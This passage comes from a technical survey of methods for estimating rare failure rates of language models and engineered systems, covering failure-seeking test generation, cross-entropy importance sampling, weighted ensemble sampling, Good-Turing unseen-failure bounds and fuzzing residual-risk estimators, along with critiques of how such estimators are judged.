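where λ is the score that counts as a failure and β sets how much benefit of the doubt uncertain questions get. Among these, it picks the one with the highest variance. A likely failure with an uncertainty of 20 points therefore comes before a nearly certain failure with an uncertainty of 5. The experiments on discovery used text embeddings, so questions that every source model had passed could still come up.

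The method can also have a language model write new questions. If the evaluator shows it several difficult problems about counting apples, it tends to write more problems about counting apples. To avoid this, the procedure chooses the topic separately from the kind of difficulty:

1. The evaluator sorts the existing questions into topics, such as shopping or history.
2. The method picks a topic, favouring topics with many failures so far and topics it has rarely tried.
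3. The discovery rule picks a few questions that the tested model is likely to fail, from any topic.
4. The generator writes a new question on the chosen topic with the same pattern of reasoning, and solves it.
5. The tested model answers the question, and the method updates the surrogate and the record for that topic.

The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Gemini 3 Pro writing the questions and 100 tests per run. The diversity score combines how evenly the questions cover the topics with how much their embeddings differ, and a higher score means more variety.

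| Source of the questions | StrategyQA style: failed | Diversity | GSM8K style: failed | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random existing questions | 17% | 0.59 | 7% | 0.59 |
| Existing questions, discovery rule | 48% | 0.54 | 30% | 0.55 |
| New questions, no guidance | 30% | 0.64 | 7% | 0.69 |
| New questions modelled on random ones | 22% | 0.74 | 6% | 0.75 |
| New questions modelled on likely failures | 40% | 0.71 | 28% | 0.73 |
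| The same, with a chosen topic | 26% | 0.74 | 31% | 0.73 |

The surrogate made a big difference in mathematics, where questions modelled on likely failures caused more than four times as many failures as questions modelled on random ones. On StrategyQA, the benefit was less clear. Choosing a topic reduced the share of failures from 40% to 26%, below the 30% the generator achieved with no guidance, and added only a little diversity. Guidance helped more with GPT-5, a stronger model. A version of the topic method with tuned embeddings produced failures on 19% of StrategyQA-style questions, compared with 5% for unguided generation.

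These percentages depend on the generator's answers being right. The researchers checked 80 of the questions by hand and found that Gemini 3 Pro had answered 72 correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also wrong on 7 of the other 8, usually with the same answer, so they argue that the reported failure rates are, if anything, too low.

That argument doesn't apply to questions with no correct answer. Two of the paper's five examples of mathematics failures are questions with contradictory conditions. In one, Sarah answers 15 quiz questions and gets three times as many right as wrong, which would mean 3.75 wrong answers. The score of 1.0 for that question reflects the generator more than the tested model.

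### Why generated tests cannot simply enter the rate

A valid generated question that the model gets wrong proves that a failure exists. But if the model gets 31 of 100 generated questions wrong, that doesn't mean it fails on 31% of the questions people ask. In the GSM8K experiment, the model got only 7% of the randomly chosen existing questions wrong.

To correct for this, the evaluator would need the weight Q(x)/g(x) for every generated question, including the successes. For text, both probabilities are usually unknown. The probability g(x) depends on the example questions, the topic and the generator, all of which can change from test to test. Even with access to the generator's word probabilities, the evaluator would have to sum over every combination of topic and examples that could have led to the same question. Q(x), the probability that a user would send exactly that question, is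 extremely small and almost impossible to estimate.

Evaluators can estimate a failure rate from artificial inputs if they can assign probabilities to the conditions that produce them. The runway images in the study by Moss and colleagues were all artificial, but each came from an angle and a distance with an assumed probability, so the evaluators could calculate how much each result should count. The resulting rate is only as realistic as those assumed probabilities, which Moss and colleagues recommend learning from flight data.

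An evaluator can still use generated failures to decide where to measure, then estimate the failure rate there from a random sample of real requests. Suppose the generated failures suggest that a support assistant often fails when a customer asks for a refund in a different currency. The evaluator finds in the request logs that such requests make up 0.2% of all requests. They test the assistant on a random sample of 50 of them, and it fails on 30. This type of request therefore adds about 0.002 × 0.6, or 0.12 percentage points, to the overall failure rate.

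Bayesian quadrature doesn't use selection probabilities, but adding generated questions to the surrogate's data can still bias its estimate, even if the evaluator averages the surrogate's predictions over real questions only. The generator is designed to write questions that are hard for the tested model, often in ways that the embeddings don't capture. A trick question about apples may have nearly the same embedding as an ordinary one, so a failure on the trick question would raise the predicted risk for ordinary questions about apples. This is the preferential sampling problem described earlier.

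## What changes when failures are very rare?

If a system fails once in a thousand inputs, a random sample of 2,000 tests contains two failures on average, and about one in seven such samples contains none. The standard error of the estimated failure rate is 71% of the true rate.

Stratified sampling and importance sampling can reduce this error, but only if the evaluator knows roughly where the failures are. Suppose 1% of the inputs account for 95% of the failures. If the evaluator can identify those inputs in advance, Neyman allocation reduces the standard error to 22% of the failure rate. Without that knowledge, most designs help little, because a pilot finds no failures in any stratum and a surrogate trained on pass/fail results has only passes to learn from. Below about one failure in a thousand, an evaluator with a few thousand tests therefore has to find the failures before measuring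 how common they are.

More tests lower this limit but don't remove it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a very large random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, in which the company removes the old model's reply and has a new model write another. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations across several models, and its predictions of how often each kind of bad behaviour would occur after release were typically off by a factor of 1.5. But it does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and for those it relies on tests designed to provoke failures.

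### Problems with adjustable parts

Engineers call a success rate of 99.999%, or one failure in 100,000, "five nines". To make such rates measurable, Kim and colleagues wrote nine templates for school mathematics problems. In one template, someone juggles a number of balls, some fraction of the balls are golf balls, and some fraction of the golf balls are blue. The name, place, type of ball, number and both fractions are parameters, and every combination is equally likely. The evaluator therefore knows the exact probability of each input, as importance sampling requires.

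As described earlier, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures on this template occurred when the second fraction was 2/7. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a similar weakness on a problem about mixing sugar and water in a given ratio. In 86% of its failures, the water part of the ratio was 1. The model tended to convert one cup into 16 teaspoons, which the problem didn't ask for.

### The cross-entropy method

The ideal proposal for a system with fixed results contains only failures, and nobody can write it down in advance. The *cross-entropy method*, which Kroese, in *Cross-Entropy Method*, credits to R. Y. Rubinstein, looks for the closest substitute among distributions that are easy to sample from. It measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

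D(g*, g) = Σ g*(x) ln( g*(x)/g(x) ),

where g* is the ideal proposal and g is the substitute. The divergence is zero if the two are identical, and it becomes large if g rarely produces inputs that are common under g*.

Kim and colleagues consider only proposals that draw each parameter independently. The closest of these gives every value a probability equal to its share of the failures, so 2/7 would get 82%. The evaluator doesn't know these shares and estimates them in rounds:

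1. **Sample.** The evaluator draws between 500 and 100,000 problems from the current proposal and runs the model on them. In the first round, all values are equally likely.
2. **Keep the failures.** If there are none, the proposal stays the same for the next round.
3. **Reweight.** Each failure gets the weight P(x)/g(x), where P is the original distribution. Without this step, a value that the proposal already favours would seem more prone to failure simply because the evaluator tested it more often.
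4. **Update.** The new probability of each value is its share of the total weight of the failures.
5. **Smooth.** The next proposal is 10% the new probabilities and 90% the old ones, so that a few chance failures can't take it over.
6. **Mix in the original distribution.** After ten rounds, the evaluator replaces a fixed share λ of the proposal with the original distribution to limit the weights. Kim and colleagues tried 10%, 30% and 50%.
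7. **Estimate.** The evaluator draws the remaining tests from this mixture and computes the weighted failure rate. The tests from the ten rounds can count too.

The smoothing makes the proposal change slowly. There are 31 possible fractions, so 2/7 starts with a probability of 3%. If 2/7 accounts for an estimated 82% of the failures at every update, its probability rises to 11% after one round and 55% after ten.

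### How many tests the method saves

The *gain* is the number of random tests needed for a confidence interval of a given width, divided by the number the method needed for the same width, including tests used in the search. The table shows some of the results with λ at 10%. The models answered each problem several times and gave the most common answer.

| Model and problem | Answers per vote | Failure rate | Gain |
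|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fruit harvest | 16 | 0.095% | 156 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fruit harvest | 16 | 0.31% | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, lengths of fish | 16 | 0.061% | 16 |
| gpt-oss-20b, juggling | 24 | 0.034% | 4.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b, lengths of fish | 24 | 0.017% | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, dice | 16 | 7.2% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, popcorn | 16 | 2.59% | 1.0 |

The gain of 156 is exceptional. Kim and colleagues report 52 gains for this value of λ, with a median of about 2.8. Of these, 34 are above 2 and only six are above 10. The method saved nothing on the popcorn problem.

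The study also didn't measure a failure rate as low as five nines (0.001%). The lowest rate it measured was 0.017%, which is 17 times as high. Nine pairs of model and template produced no failures, so Kim and colleagues left them out of the comparison and could say only that their failure rates were probably below 0.00053%.

Even the reported gains are somewhat optimistic. Kim and colleagues ran each setting 100 times and reported it only if the 99% confidence intervals contained the true rate in at least 98 runs. They knew the true rate because they had already run the models on every version of each problem, and they simulated the tests by drawing from those stored answers. Among the settings that passed, they chose those with the narrowest intervals for the number of tests. An evaluator who doesn't know the true rate can't screen settings this way and may pick one whose intervals are too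 narrow. The paper also counts a vote among 16 answers as one test, although it takes 16 runs of the model. This doesn't change the gain, but an evaluator has to budget for all 16 runs.

### Scattered failures and majority voting

The limit set by scattered failures explains most of the small gains. Suppose a share s of the failures is scattered evenly over the inputs and the rest are concentrated in a few places. Even if the evaluator could measure the concentrated failures perfectly without using any tests, the scattered ones would still occur at a rate of sp, where p is the overall failure rate, and estimating that rate from n tests has a variance of about sp/n. Simple random sampling estimates the overall rate with a variance of about p/n, so the gain can't be more than about 1/s. If 18% of the failures are scattered, the gain is at most about 5.6, however well the proposal finds the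 other 82%.

Majority voting raises the gain because it removes scattered failures. Suppose all the wrong answers to an input agree and a tie counts as a failure. If a single answer is wrong 10% of the time, a vote among 16 answers fails about 6 times in 100,000. If a single answer is wrong 70% of the time, the vote fails 97% of the time. Voting therefore turns most inputs into near-certain passes or near-certain failures, and a proposal can concentrate on the inputs that fail.

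This effect can be very strong. On the fruit problem, Gemini's gain rose from 1.1 with four answers per vote to 2.8 with eight and 156 with sixteen. Kim and colleagues measured how far the failures departed from an even spread over each parameter's values. With sixteen answers, the departure was as large as possible for two parameters, so practically all the failures shared the same two numbers. These were presumably 35 and 43, since the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. Only 150 of the template's 81,000 versions contain both numbers, and a failure rate of 0.095% implies that the model failed on about half of them.

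Voting also changes what the evaluator is measuring. On the same problem, the failure rate was 0.87% when voting over four answers and 0.095% when voting over sixteen. A user who gets a single answer doesn't benefit from voting, so the lower rate would be the wrong one to report for that use.

### What independent parameters miss

Drawing each parameter independently works well when all the failures involve the same pair of numbers, but less well when they involve several pairs. Suppose a model fails on 35 × 43 and equally often on 20 × 17. The update gives 35 and 20 a probability of one half each, and does the same for 43 and 17. Half the tests then go to 35 × 17 and 20 × 43, which the model gets right. If the model instead failed on four combinations of three parameters, with no values in common, only 4 of the 64 combinations the proposal favours would fail, or about 6%.

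The weights keep the estimate unbiased, so the only loss is efficiency. An evaluator could instead use a mixture of several distributions, each aimed at one combination. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) discusses such mixtures for engineering systems but warns that estimates become less stable when failures occur in several separate regions.

### The proposal as a map

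The tests that estimate the failure rate also show where the system fails. If a value's probability is much higher in the final proposal than it was at the start, that value occurs in many of the failures. Kim and colleagues suggest using these values as test cases or as training data to repair the system.

But the proposal contains each value's share of the failures, not the probability of failure given that value. To get that probability, the evaluator multiplies the share by the overall failure rate and divides by how often the value occurs. For 2/7, this is 0.82 × 0.00034 ÷ (1/31), or about 1%. So gpt-oss-20b answers about 99% of the juggling problems with 2/7 correctly, even though most of its failures involve that fraction.

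To find a narrower cause, a developer has to look at the failed tests. In one, the model calculates 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. The proposal can't show which combinations of values lead to failures, because it has a separate list of probabilities for each parameter. It also can't show weaknesses related to features that the template doesn't vary, such as the order of the sentences.

### When the first round finds no failures

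The cross-entropy method still needs some failures to learn from. If the failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and each round has 10,000 tests, there is a 37% chance of seeing no failures in ten rounds, and the proposal would then never change. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes the same problem with an importance sampling method that searches for inputs on which a language model produces a rare output. For the rarest outputs, the search often finds no such input, so the estimate is zero.

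The usual solution is to use a graded score and approach failure in stages. Kroese describes a version of the cross-entropy method that keeps the worst 1% to 10% of results in each round, whether or not they count as failures. The next round favours similar inputs, so the worst results get worse until they cross the failure threshold. Corso and colleagues note that researchers have used the cross-entropy method to estimate how often aircraft collision avoidance systems fail. The distance between two aircraft is a natural score for these systems. A mathematics answer is only right or wrong, but the share of wrong answers in each vote could serve as a score. Kim and colleagues instead keep only outright failures.

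Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use stages to measure how often a prompt makes a language model write an extremely long answer. They first had to define a distribution of prompts. They draw 200 random numbers from a normal distribution and convert them into 40 *tokens* (words or parts of words) using the embeddings of a small language model. The estimate then proceeds as follows:

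1. The evaluator runs 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest answers. The shortest of these answers sets the first threshold.
2. The evaluator makes small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts and accepts a change only if the new answer also reaches the threshold. This takes 900 more tests and gives a new set of 1,000.
3. The evaluator again keeps the top 100, raises the threshold and repeats, until at least a tenth of a set reaches the target length.
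4. The estimated rate is 0.1 for each threshold passed, multiplied by the share of the last set that reaches the target.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the last set reached the target of 20,000. The estimated rate was 0.1³ × 0.335, or 0.034%, from 3,700 tests. A random sample of that size would have contained about one answer that long. In four cases where direct sampling was also feasible, the average of five runs fell within the direct sample's 95% interval. Eshra and colleagues do not claim to have confirmed the method's accuracy for much rarer events.

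The collected prompts show what triggers long answers, but the rate applies only to this artificial distribution. For one Nvidia model, the rate fell from 54.5% to 0.9% when the evaluators built the prompts with a different model's embeddings. The prompts are also far from normal use. Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of them in the first round. The method is better for comparing models on the same prompts than for predicting failures in practice.

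### Finding the centre of a failure region

Chip designers have a more realistic distribution. Manufacturing makes every transistor slightly different, and engineers can describe this variation with known probabilities. *HOLMES* (Xing, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often this variation makes a memory circuit too slow to read. The circuits have between 108 and 1,152 varying quantities, and each simulation takes about five seconds.

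HOLMES looks for the *failure centre*, the most probable input that fails. If every quantity follows the same normal distribution around its intended value, this is the failing circuit closest to the intended design. The steps are:

1. The evaluator simulates some random circuits and labels them as passes or failures.
2. A classifier called TabPFN uses these labels to predict the failure probability of other circuits. Its developers trained it in advance on artificial tables, so it doesn't need retraining for each problem.
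3. The evaluator scores the known failures and the untested candidates by how probable they are and how likely they are to fail, and averages the 50 with the highest scores. This average is the estimated failure centre.
4. The new proposal is a normal distribution around that centre, stretched in the directions in which the 50 circuits differ most.
5. The evaluator draws the next tests from a mixture of this proposal and the original distribution. The proposal's share grows if many of its tests fail and shrinks if few do.

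The steps repeat until the estimate stops changing much. HOLMES used 1,700 to 13,000 simulations, and its estimates were within 5.9% of those from random samples of 61,000 to 100,000. Most of these differences are too small to be meaningful, since the random samples had standard errors of up to 6%. But the choice of classifier clearly mattered. When Xing and colleagues replaced TabPFN with each of ten standard classifiers on one circuit, the error rose from 0.1% to between 29% and 74%.

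The circuits failed between 0.26% and 3.6% of the time, so the experiments don't show how well HOLMES works for the one-in-a-million failures that motivate it. The method also assumes a single dominant failure region. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) warns that a proposal that misses a region can underestimate the rate without any visible sign. Xing and colleagues saw a related problem in an older method, whose estimate settled at about 0.001% on a circuit that failed 0.88% of the time.

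Kim and colleagues' proposal distribution can favour several values of a parameter at once, so it doesn't need a single centre. HOLMES can use distance because a slightly different transistor usually makes a circuit only slightly slower or faster. Distance may be less useful for mathematics problems, where a slightly different fraction can turn a failure into a pass.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

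All these methods look for rare inputs that make a system fail. A failure can also be rare because the system occasionally produces a bad output on an input it usually handles well. Suppose two assistants each fail once in 100,000 requests. The first always fails on one request in 100,000 and never on the others, while the second has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on any given request.

Importance sampling over inputs could eliminate nearly all the tests needed for the first assistant, but it can't help with the second, because no request is riskier than another. An evaluator could measure the second assistant's overall failure rate by running a single prompt many times, but doing the same with the first would almost certainly show no failures. Real systems can have both kinds of failure, and majority voting removes most failures of the second assistant's kind.

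Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare output for one fixed prompt. Their method redistributes effort while the model is still writing:

1. The evaluator starts a fixed number of answers, each with the same weight. The weights add up to 1.
2. The model extends every answer by a few tokens, using its ordinary probabilities.
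3. The evaluator groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in a failure. Early on, the groups depend on the model's internal activations, and later on a score for the text so far.
4. Each group gets about the same number of answers. The evaluator duplicates answers in small groups and drops some from large ones, then divides each group's total weight equally among its answers.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the answers are complete. The estimated probability is the total weight of the failures.

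For example, if three promising answers have a combined weight of 1% and the evaluator turns them into 100 copies, each copy gets a weight of 0.01%. The promising answers get more attempts without counting for more in the estimate. The estimate is therefore unbiased no matter how the evaluator forms the groups, although poorly chosen groups make it less precise.

Grouping modestly reduced the number of answers needed. In the main experiment, a tiny story-writing model continued a story about a girl and a cabinet, with about a 1.2 in 100,000 chance of a toxic continuation. With 14,336 answers per run, the best grouping was as precise as direct sampling with 2.2 times as many answers, but the standard deviation of its estimates across 40 runs was still 1.6 times their average. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was less precise than direct sampling.

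Weighted ensemble sampling has a larger advantage when the definition of failure changes. Liu, Didier and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after collecting the answers, which made failures about six to seven times as common. Two methods that had learned to produce the original failures underestimated the new failure rate by about 60%. Weighted ensemble sampling gave estimates within 14% of the reference value, and within about 2% when the early groups used the model's activations.

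But weighted ensemble sampling estimates f(x), the failure probability for a single input x, so it doesn't show which inputs are dangerous. The saved answers show only how that one prompt can go wrong. An evaluator can repeat the process for many prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure probability for each request in a harmful set, using importance sampling. For most requests, 1,000 samples gave about the same result as 10,000 direct ones. An evaluator can use these estimates to rank the requests by risk, but someone still has to choose which requests to test.

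If one prompt in 10,000 has a 10% chance of failure and the others never fail, the overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000. An evaluator who measures the failure probability f(x) perfectly for 50 random prompts will find no risk 99.5% of the time. The evaluator has to search for prompts that can fail first, and measuring the probability of rare outputs is then useful for the prompts the search finds.

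## How far can a failure rate from a failure-seeking sample be trusted?

Weighted results from a failure-seeking sample give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, and the evaluator can compute its standard error. Both can be badly misleading if the search missed a failure region.

Suppose two regions, A and B, each contain 0.5% of inputs. The system always fails in both and never fails anywhere else, so its failure rate is 1%. The evaluator has found A but doesn't know about B. The proposal draws 900 of the 1,000 tests from A and the other 100 from the input distribution.

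Each test has a 0.1 × 0.005, or 1 in 2,000, chance of landing in B, so there is a 61% chance that all 1,000 tests miss it. A test that does land in B has a weight of 10, because the proposal draws inputs there a tenth as often as they occur. One such failure adds 10/1,000, or one percentage point, to the estimate.

| Tests that hit B | Probability | Estimated failure rate | Computed 95% interval |
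|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0.5% | 0.49% to 0.51% |
| 1 | 30% | 1.5% | 0% to 3.5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.5% | 0% to 5.3% |
| 3 or more | 1% | 3.5% or more | very wide |

The estimates average 1% over many repetitions because the design is unbiased, but the evaluator has only one sample, and no single sample gives an estimate close to 1%. The most likely result also has the narrowest interval, because the evaluator computes the standard error from the results that occurred, which in this case include none of the large weights that cause most of the variance. The true standard error is 0.71 percentage points, more than twice that of simple random sampling, while the computed one is usually about 0.005 points. As a result, the 95% intervals contain the true rate in only 39% of evaluations.

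The cross-entropy method has the same risk when its early rounds find only one of several failure regions, and DeepEST has it when its signal flags only some of the failures.

### What random tests can guarantee

A larger random share makes it less likely that the search misses B, and it reduces the jump when a test hits B.

| Share of the 1,000 tests drawn from the input distribution | Chance of missing B | One hit in B adds | True standard error (points) |
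|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 1.0 point | 0.71 |
| 20% | 37% | 0.5 points | 0.50 |
| 50% | 8% | 0.2 points | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.7% | 0.1 points | 0.31 |

The evaluator can also report a range that accounts for how few tests fell outside A. With 100 random tests and no failures outside A, the rule of three puts the failure rate there at no more than about 3%. Adding the 0.5% from A gives a range of 0.5% to 3.5%, which contains the true rate and shows how little the evaluation has established. Most of the 900 tests in A were unnecessary, since 50 failures in 50 tests would already show that A fails at least 94% of the time. Drawing the other 950 tests at random would almost certainly find B. If those tests found no failures outside A, the upper limit on the failure rate there would be about 0.3%.

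An *independent random audit* checks the search against a separate random sample, like the fixed random share described earlier. In the example, 300 audit tests would contain three failures on average, while the search had led the evaluator to expect one or two. That difference is too small to notice. But the audit has a 78% chance of finding at least one failure in B, and any failure outside A shows that the search missed something. Evaluators should therefore check where the audit failures occur as well as how many there are. For very rare failures, though, an audit of practical size will usually find none.

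### Regions chosen because they looked bad

A failure-seeking evaluation often ends with a list of the worst regions and their failure rates. These rates tend to be too high, because the evaluator picked the regions for their high measured rates, which are partly due to chance.

Suppose an evaluator divides requests into 50 groups and runs 20 tests in each, and every group has a true failure rate of 5%. On average, the group with the highest observed failure rate will show about 18%. The overestimate is even larger if the evaluator draws a region's boundary around failures already found, because the region is then certain to contain them.

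The remedy is to settle the region's definition and then estimate its failure rate only from new random tests inside it. In this example, the new tests would show about 5%. But they correct the estimates only for regions that the evaluator selects. A region with a true failure rate of 10% shows no failures in 20 tests about 12% of the time, and the evaluator would then not select it for retesting.

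### Stopping when the results look good

The evaluator can also bias the result by choosing when to stop. Suppose the evaluator plans to stop after 300 tests in a row without a failure and report that the rate is below 1%. After each failure, the developers apply a fix and the count restarts. If the fixes do nothing and the true rate stays at 2%, any one run of 300 tests has a 0.2% chance of passing. But an evaluator willing to run 10,000 tests starts about 195 such runs, and the chance that one of them passes is about 37%.

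Writing this rule down in advance would not make the claim valid, because the rule of three assumes a fixed number of tests. The evaluator can fix the number of tests and the version of the system, which is simple but wastes tests if the answer becomes clear early. Alternatively, the evaluator can use a bound that stays valid however often they check it.

### An upper bound that allows for missed regions

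In some physical systems, engineers know enough about the shape of the failure regions to bound how much they could have missed. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses such knowledge to estimate an upper bound on the failure rate instead of the rate itself.

An evaluation that misses a failure region can greatly underestimate the failure rate. For example, a system might take a single input that follows a standard normal distribution and fail when that input is above 4 or below −3. If the evaluator draws tests from a proposal distribution centred on 4, a test will fall below −3 only about once in a trillion draws. The estimate will look precise but will be only about 2% of the true rate, because failures below −3 are far more common in use than failures above 4.

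Their method, Deep-PrAE, assumes that failure regions are *orthogonally monotone*. If an input fails, then every input that is at least as extreme in every variable also fails. It follows that if an input passes, every input that is no more extreme in any variable passes too. The method then works as follows:

1. The evaluator runs tests spread widely over the input space.
2. Each passed test certifies a box of safe inputs between itself and the origin. Everything outside these boxes might fail, so the true failures all lie in this larger set.
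3. The boundary of that set is jagged, which makes it hard to sample from efficiently. The evaluator trains a neural network to draw a smoother boundary, then adjusts its cutoff until every input on the safe side lies inside a certified box.
4. The evaluator finds the most probable input in each part of the possible failure set and centres one component of the proposal on each.
5. Importance sampling estimates the probability of the whole set. This step needs only the network, with no further runs of the system.

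The result is an upper bound on the failure rate, apart from a small sampling error. Failed tests give a lower bound in the same way, because any case more extreme than a failed one must also fail.

In a two-dimensional example with two separate failure areas, the cross-entropy method found only one and underestimated the failure rate by half. In the less extreme versions of the problem, it reported an error below 1%. The Deep-PrAE bounds contained the true rate in every version. Deep-PrAE also gave upper and lower bounds in a simulation of a self-driving car following another vehicle, but this is weaker evidence because the true crash rate was unknown.

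The theory also assumes that the inputs follow a known normal distribution or something similar. Monotonicity is plausible for a car in front that brakes harder and harder, but it makes little sense for a chatbot, because requests have no natural order from mild to extreme. It fails even for arithmetic if a model gets 2/7 wrong and 3/7 right. The bound can also be very loose when there are many variables. With 15 variables, as in the driving example, passing a test halfway along every axis certifies only 1/32,768 of the space by volume.

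### Estimating what is still unseen

Another approach uses failures that have occurred only once to estimate the probability of kinds that haven't occurred yet. The *Good-Turing estimate* is

probability that the next test shows a new kind = (kinds seen exactly once) / (number of tests).

The chance that one more random test shows a new kind of failure is about equal to the fraction of tests so far whose kind of failure occurred only once. This is because, if a failed test is removed at random, its kind of failure is missing from the remaining tests exactly when that kind occurred once. If 1,000 random tests contain twelve kinds of failure, four of which occurred once, the chance that the next test shows a new kind is about 0.4%. The total failure rate also includes the known kinds, unless developers have fixed them.

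Marcel Böhme brought the idea to *fuzzing*, which feeds software huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to try to make it crash. *STADS* (2018) describes a fuzzer running on an image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs there were no crashes, but 447 paths through the code had occurred exactly once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was about 8 in 10 million. Since a crash would count as a new path, the chance of a crash is no higher than this, but only for inputs that this fuzzer can generate.

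The number means something different if the tests come from users. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the same fraction to reports from beta testers, provided that every encounter with a defect is counted, not just the first report of it. The result, which they call a conservative upper bound, is conservative only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true unseen probability averaged 27.7%. The estimate was below the true value in 47% of the samples, so, as in the two-region example, a good average does not make the estimate from a single sample reliable.

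A margin of error can fix this, but it may be very wide. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that, for N independent tests from one fixed distribution, the estimate is within

1/N + 2.42 √( ln(4/γ) / N )

of the true unseen probability, except with probability γ. For 1,000 tests and γ = 0.05, that is 16 percentage points. Getting it down to one point would take about 260,000 tests. The guarantee covers the worst case, so typical errors are much smaller, but it is too weak to support a claim about rare failures.

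Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, combine an upper bound on unseen failures with the freedom to stop at any time. They describe the idea as a bet. To rule out a candidate value u for the unseen probability, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that new kinds of failure are rarer than u. Each test multiplies the money by

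1 + λ(u − z),

where z is 1 if the test shows a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ is the stake, between 0 and 1. If the true probability is u or higher, the bet has no expected profit, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. Once the money reaches 20, the evaluator can rule out u with 95% confidence, no matter how many times they have looked.

With the full stake and no new kinds of failure in t tests, the money reaches 20 when u is about 3/t, which matches the rule of three, though the actual bound is somewhat higher. The unseen probability falls as testing finds new kinds, so a gambler who started early may have lost heavily before it fell below u. The algorithm therefore averages over gamblers with different starting times and stakes.

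On a set of real coding-agent sessions, this gave tighter bounds than both a Good-Turing bound corrected for repeated checking and an uncorrected one, which is valid only for a single check. The evaluator still has to decide what counts as a new kind of failure. For the same system, the bound will fall sooner if all data losses count as one kind than if each cause counts separately. A low bound also doesn't account for known failures whose fixes don't work.

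One example of a kind of input is not enough to measure its failure rate. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good-Turing idea with a threshold, so that it covers the share of use from kinds of input with too few examples, including those with none.

### Why adaptive search disturbs these estimates

Good-Turing estimates assume that every test comes from the same distribution. Blackbox fuzzing satisfies this assumption because it doesn't use earlier results to choose inputs. Greybox fuzzing violates it by keeping inputs that reached new code and making variants of them, so each discovery changes the chance of the next.

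*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in greybox campaigns. An engineer who relies on them may stop testing when it would still take orders of magnitude more tests to reach the acceptable risk.

Attempts to correct for this have had mixed results. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) tested three estimators in 24-hour greybox campaigns on eight programs. One gave estimates that were too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program and about 2,600 on average. The other two typically gave estimates that were too high, by factors of about 30 and 70.

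The third estimator, which is their own, corrects a separate problem. One run of a program can reach many new pieces of code at once, and the usual method counts each as a separate discovery. In their illustration, a first run that covers 23 pieces gives a "probability" of 23. Their estimator instead uses the number of runs that contain something seen only once, which can't exceed the total number of runs. In blackbox fuzzing, this reduced the median error to a fifth. The same problem could arise in an AI evaluation if one long agent session contains several new failures.

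Some researchers have suggested that adaptive estimates become reliable late in a fuzzing campaign, once the number of pieces of code reached exactly once equals the number reached exactly twice. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, have published a plan to test this for estimates of how much code a fuzzer can reach, but no results yet.

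Searching for chatbot failures by writing variants of each one found has a similar effect. Each kind of failure soon turns up several times, so few kinds occur only once, and the Good-Turing estimate drops towards zero even if the search has covered only a small part of the input space. Evaluators should calculate the estimate from the random tests alone.

### How to judge an estimator

Researchers usually judge an estimator by running it many times on data with a known answer. Which estimator ranks best can depend on the score they use. In the two-region example, the average error is zero, the root mean squared error is 0.71 points and interval coverage is 39%. Only the coverage figure shows that the evaluator would usually report an interval that excludes the true failure rate.

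Zhu, Wu and Xu (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators*, examine two common scores for judging estimators. The mean squared error equals the squared bias plus the variance, so an estimator with little scatter can score well while being consistently wrong. A significance test for bias can reject an estimator for a negligible bias if the scatter is small enough. Zhu and colleagues compared a form of active testing with random sampling in 30 settings, and in 22 of them, which estimator came out better depended on the score.

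On ImageNet, a large photo collection, active testing had a typical error of 4.2 points with 60 labels, compared with 4.9 for random sampling. With 80 labels, active testing was still at 4.2, while random sampling had improved to 4.6. The active estimate was stuck on a bias that more labels did not remove. (This design averages estimates for groups of items and starts from prior guesses about them. It doesn't use the LURE weights, so the result is no evidence against those.)

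Zhu and colleagues propose accepting an estimator if

|average error| + t × s/√N < ε,

where s is the scatter across N repeated runs, t is about 1.7 for 100 runs, and ε is the error the user can tolerate. This is sensible for detecting bias, but it is a poor guide for someone with one sample. The scatter is divided by √N, so even a very noisy estimator can pass if the researchers repeat it often enough. Their procedure for choosing ε automatically makes this worse. It sets ε to a margin δ plus t × s/√N, so the scatter cancels out and the test only checks whether the average error is below δ. On physics questions, with δ at 0.78 points, the procedure rejected active testing after 35 labels. Yet active testing had a smaller typical error than random sampling at all three budgets in the comparison, so in a single evaluation it would usually have been the better choice.

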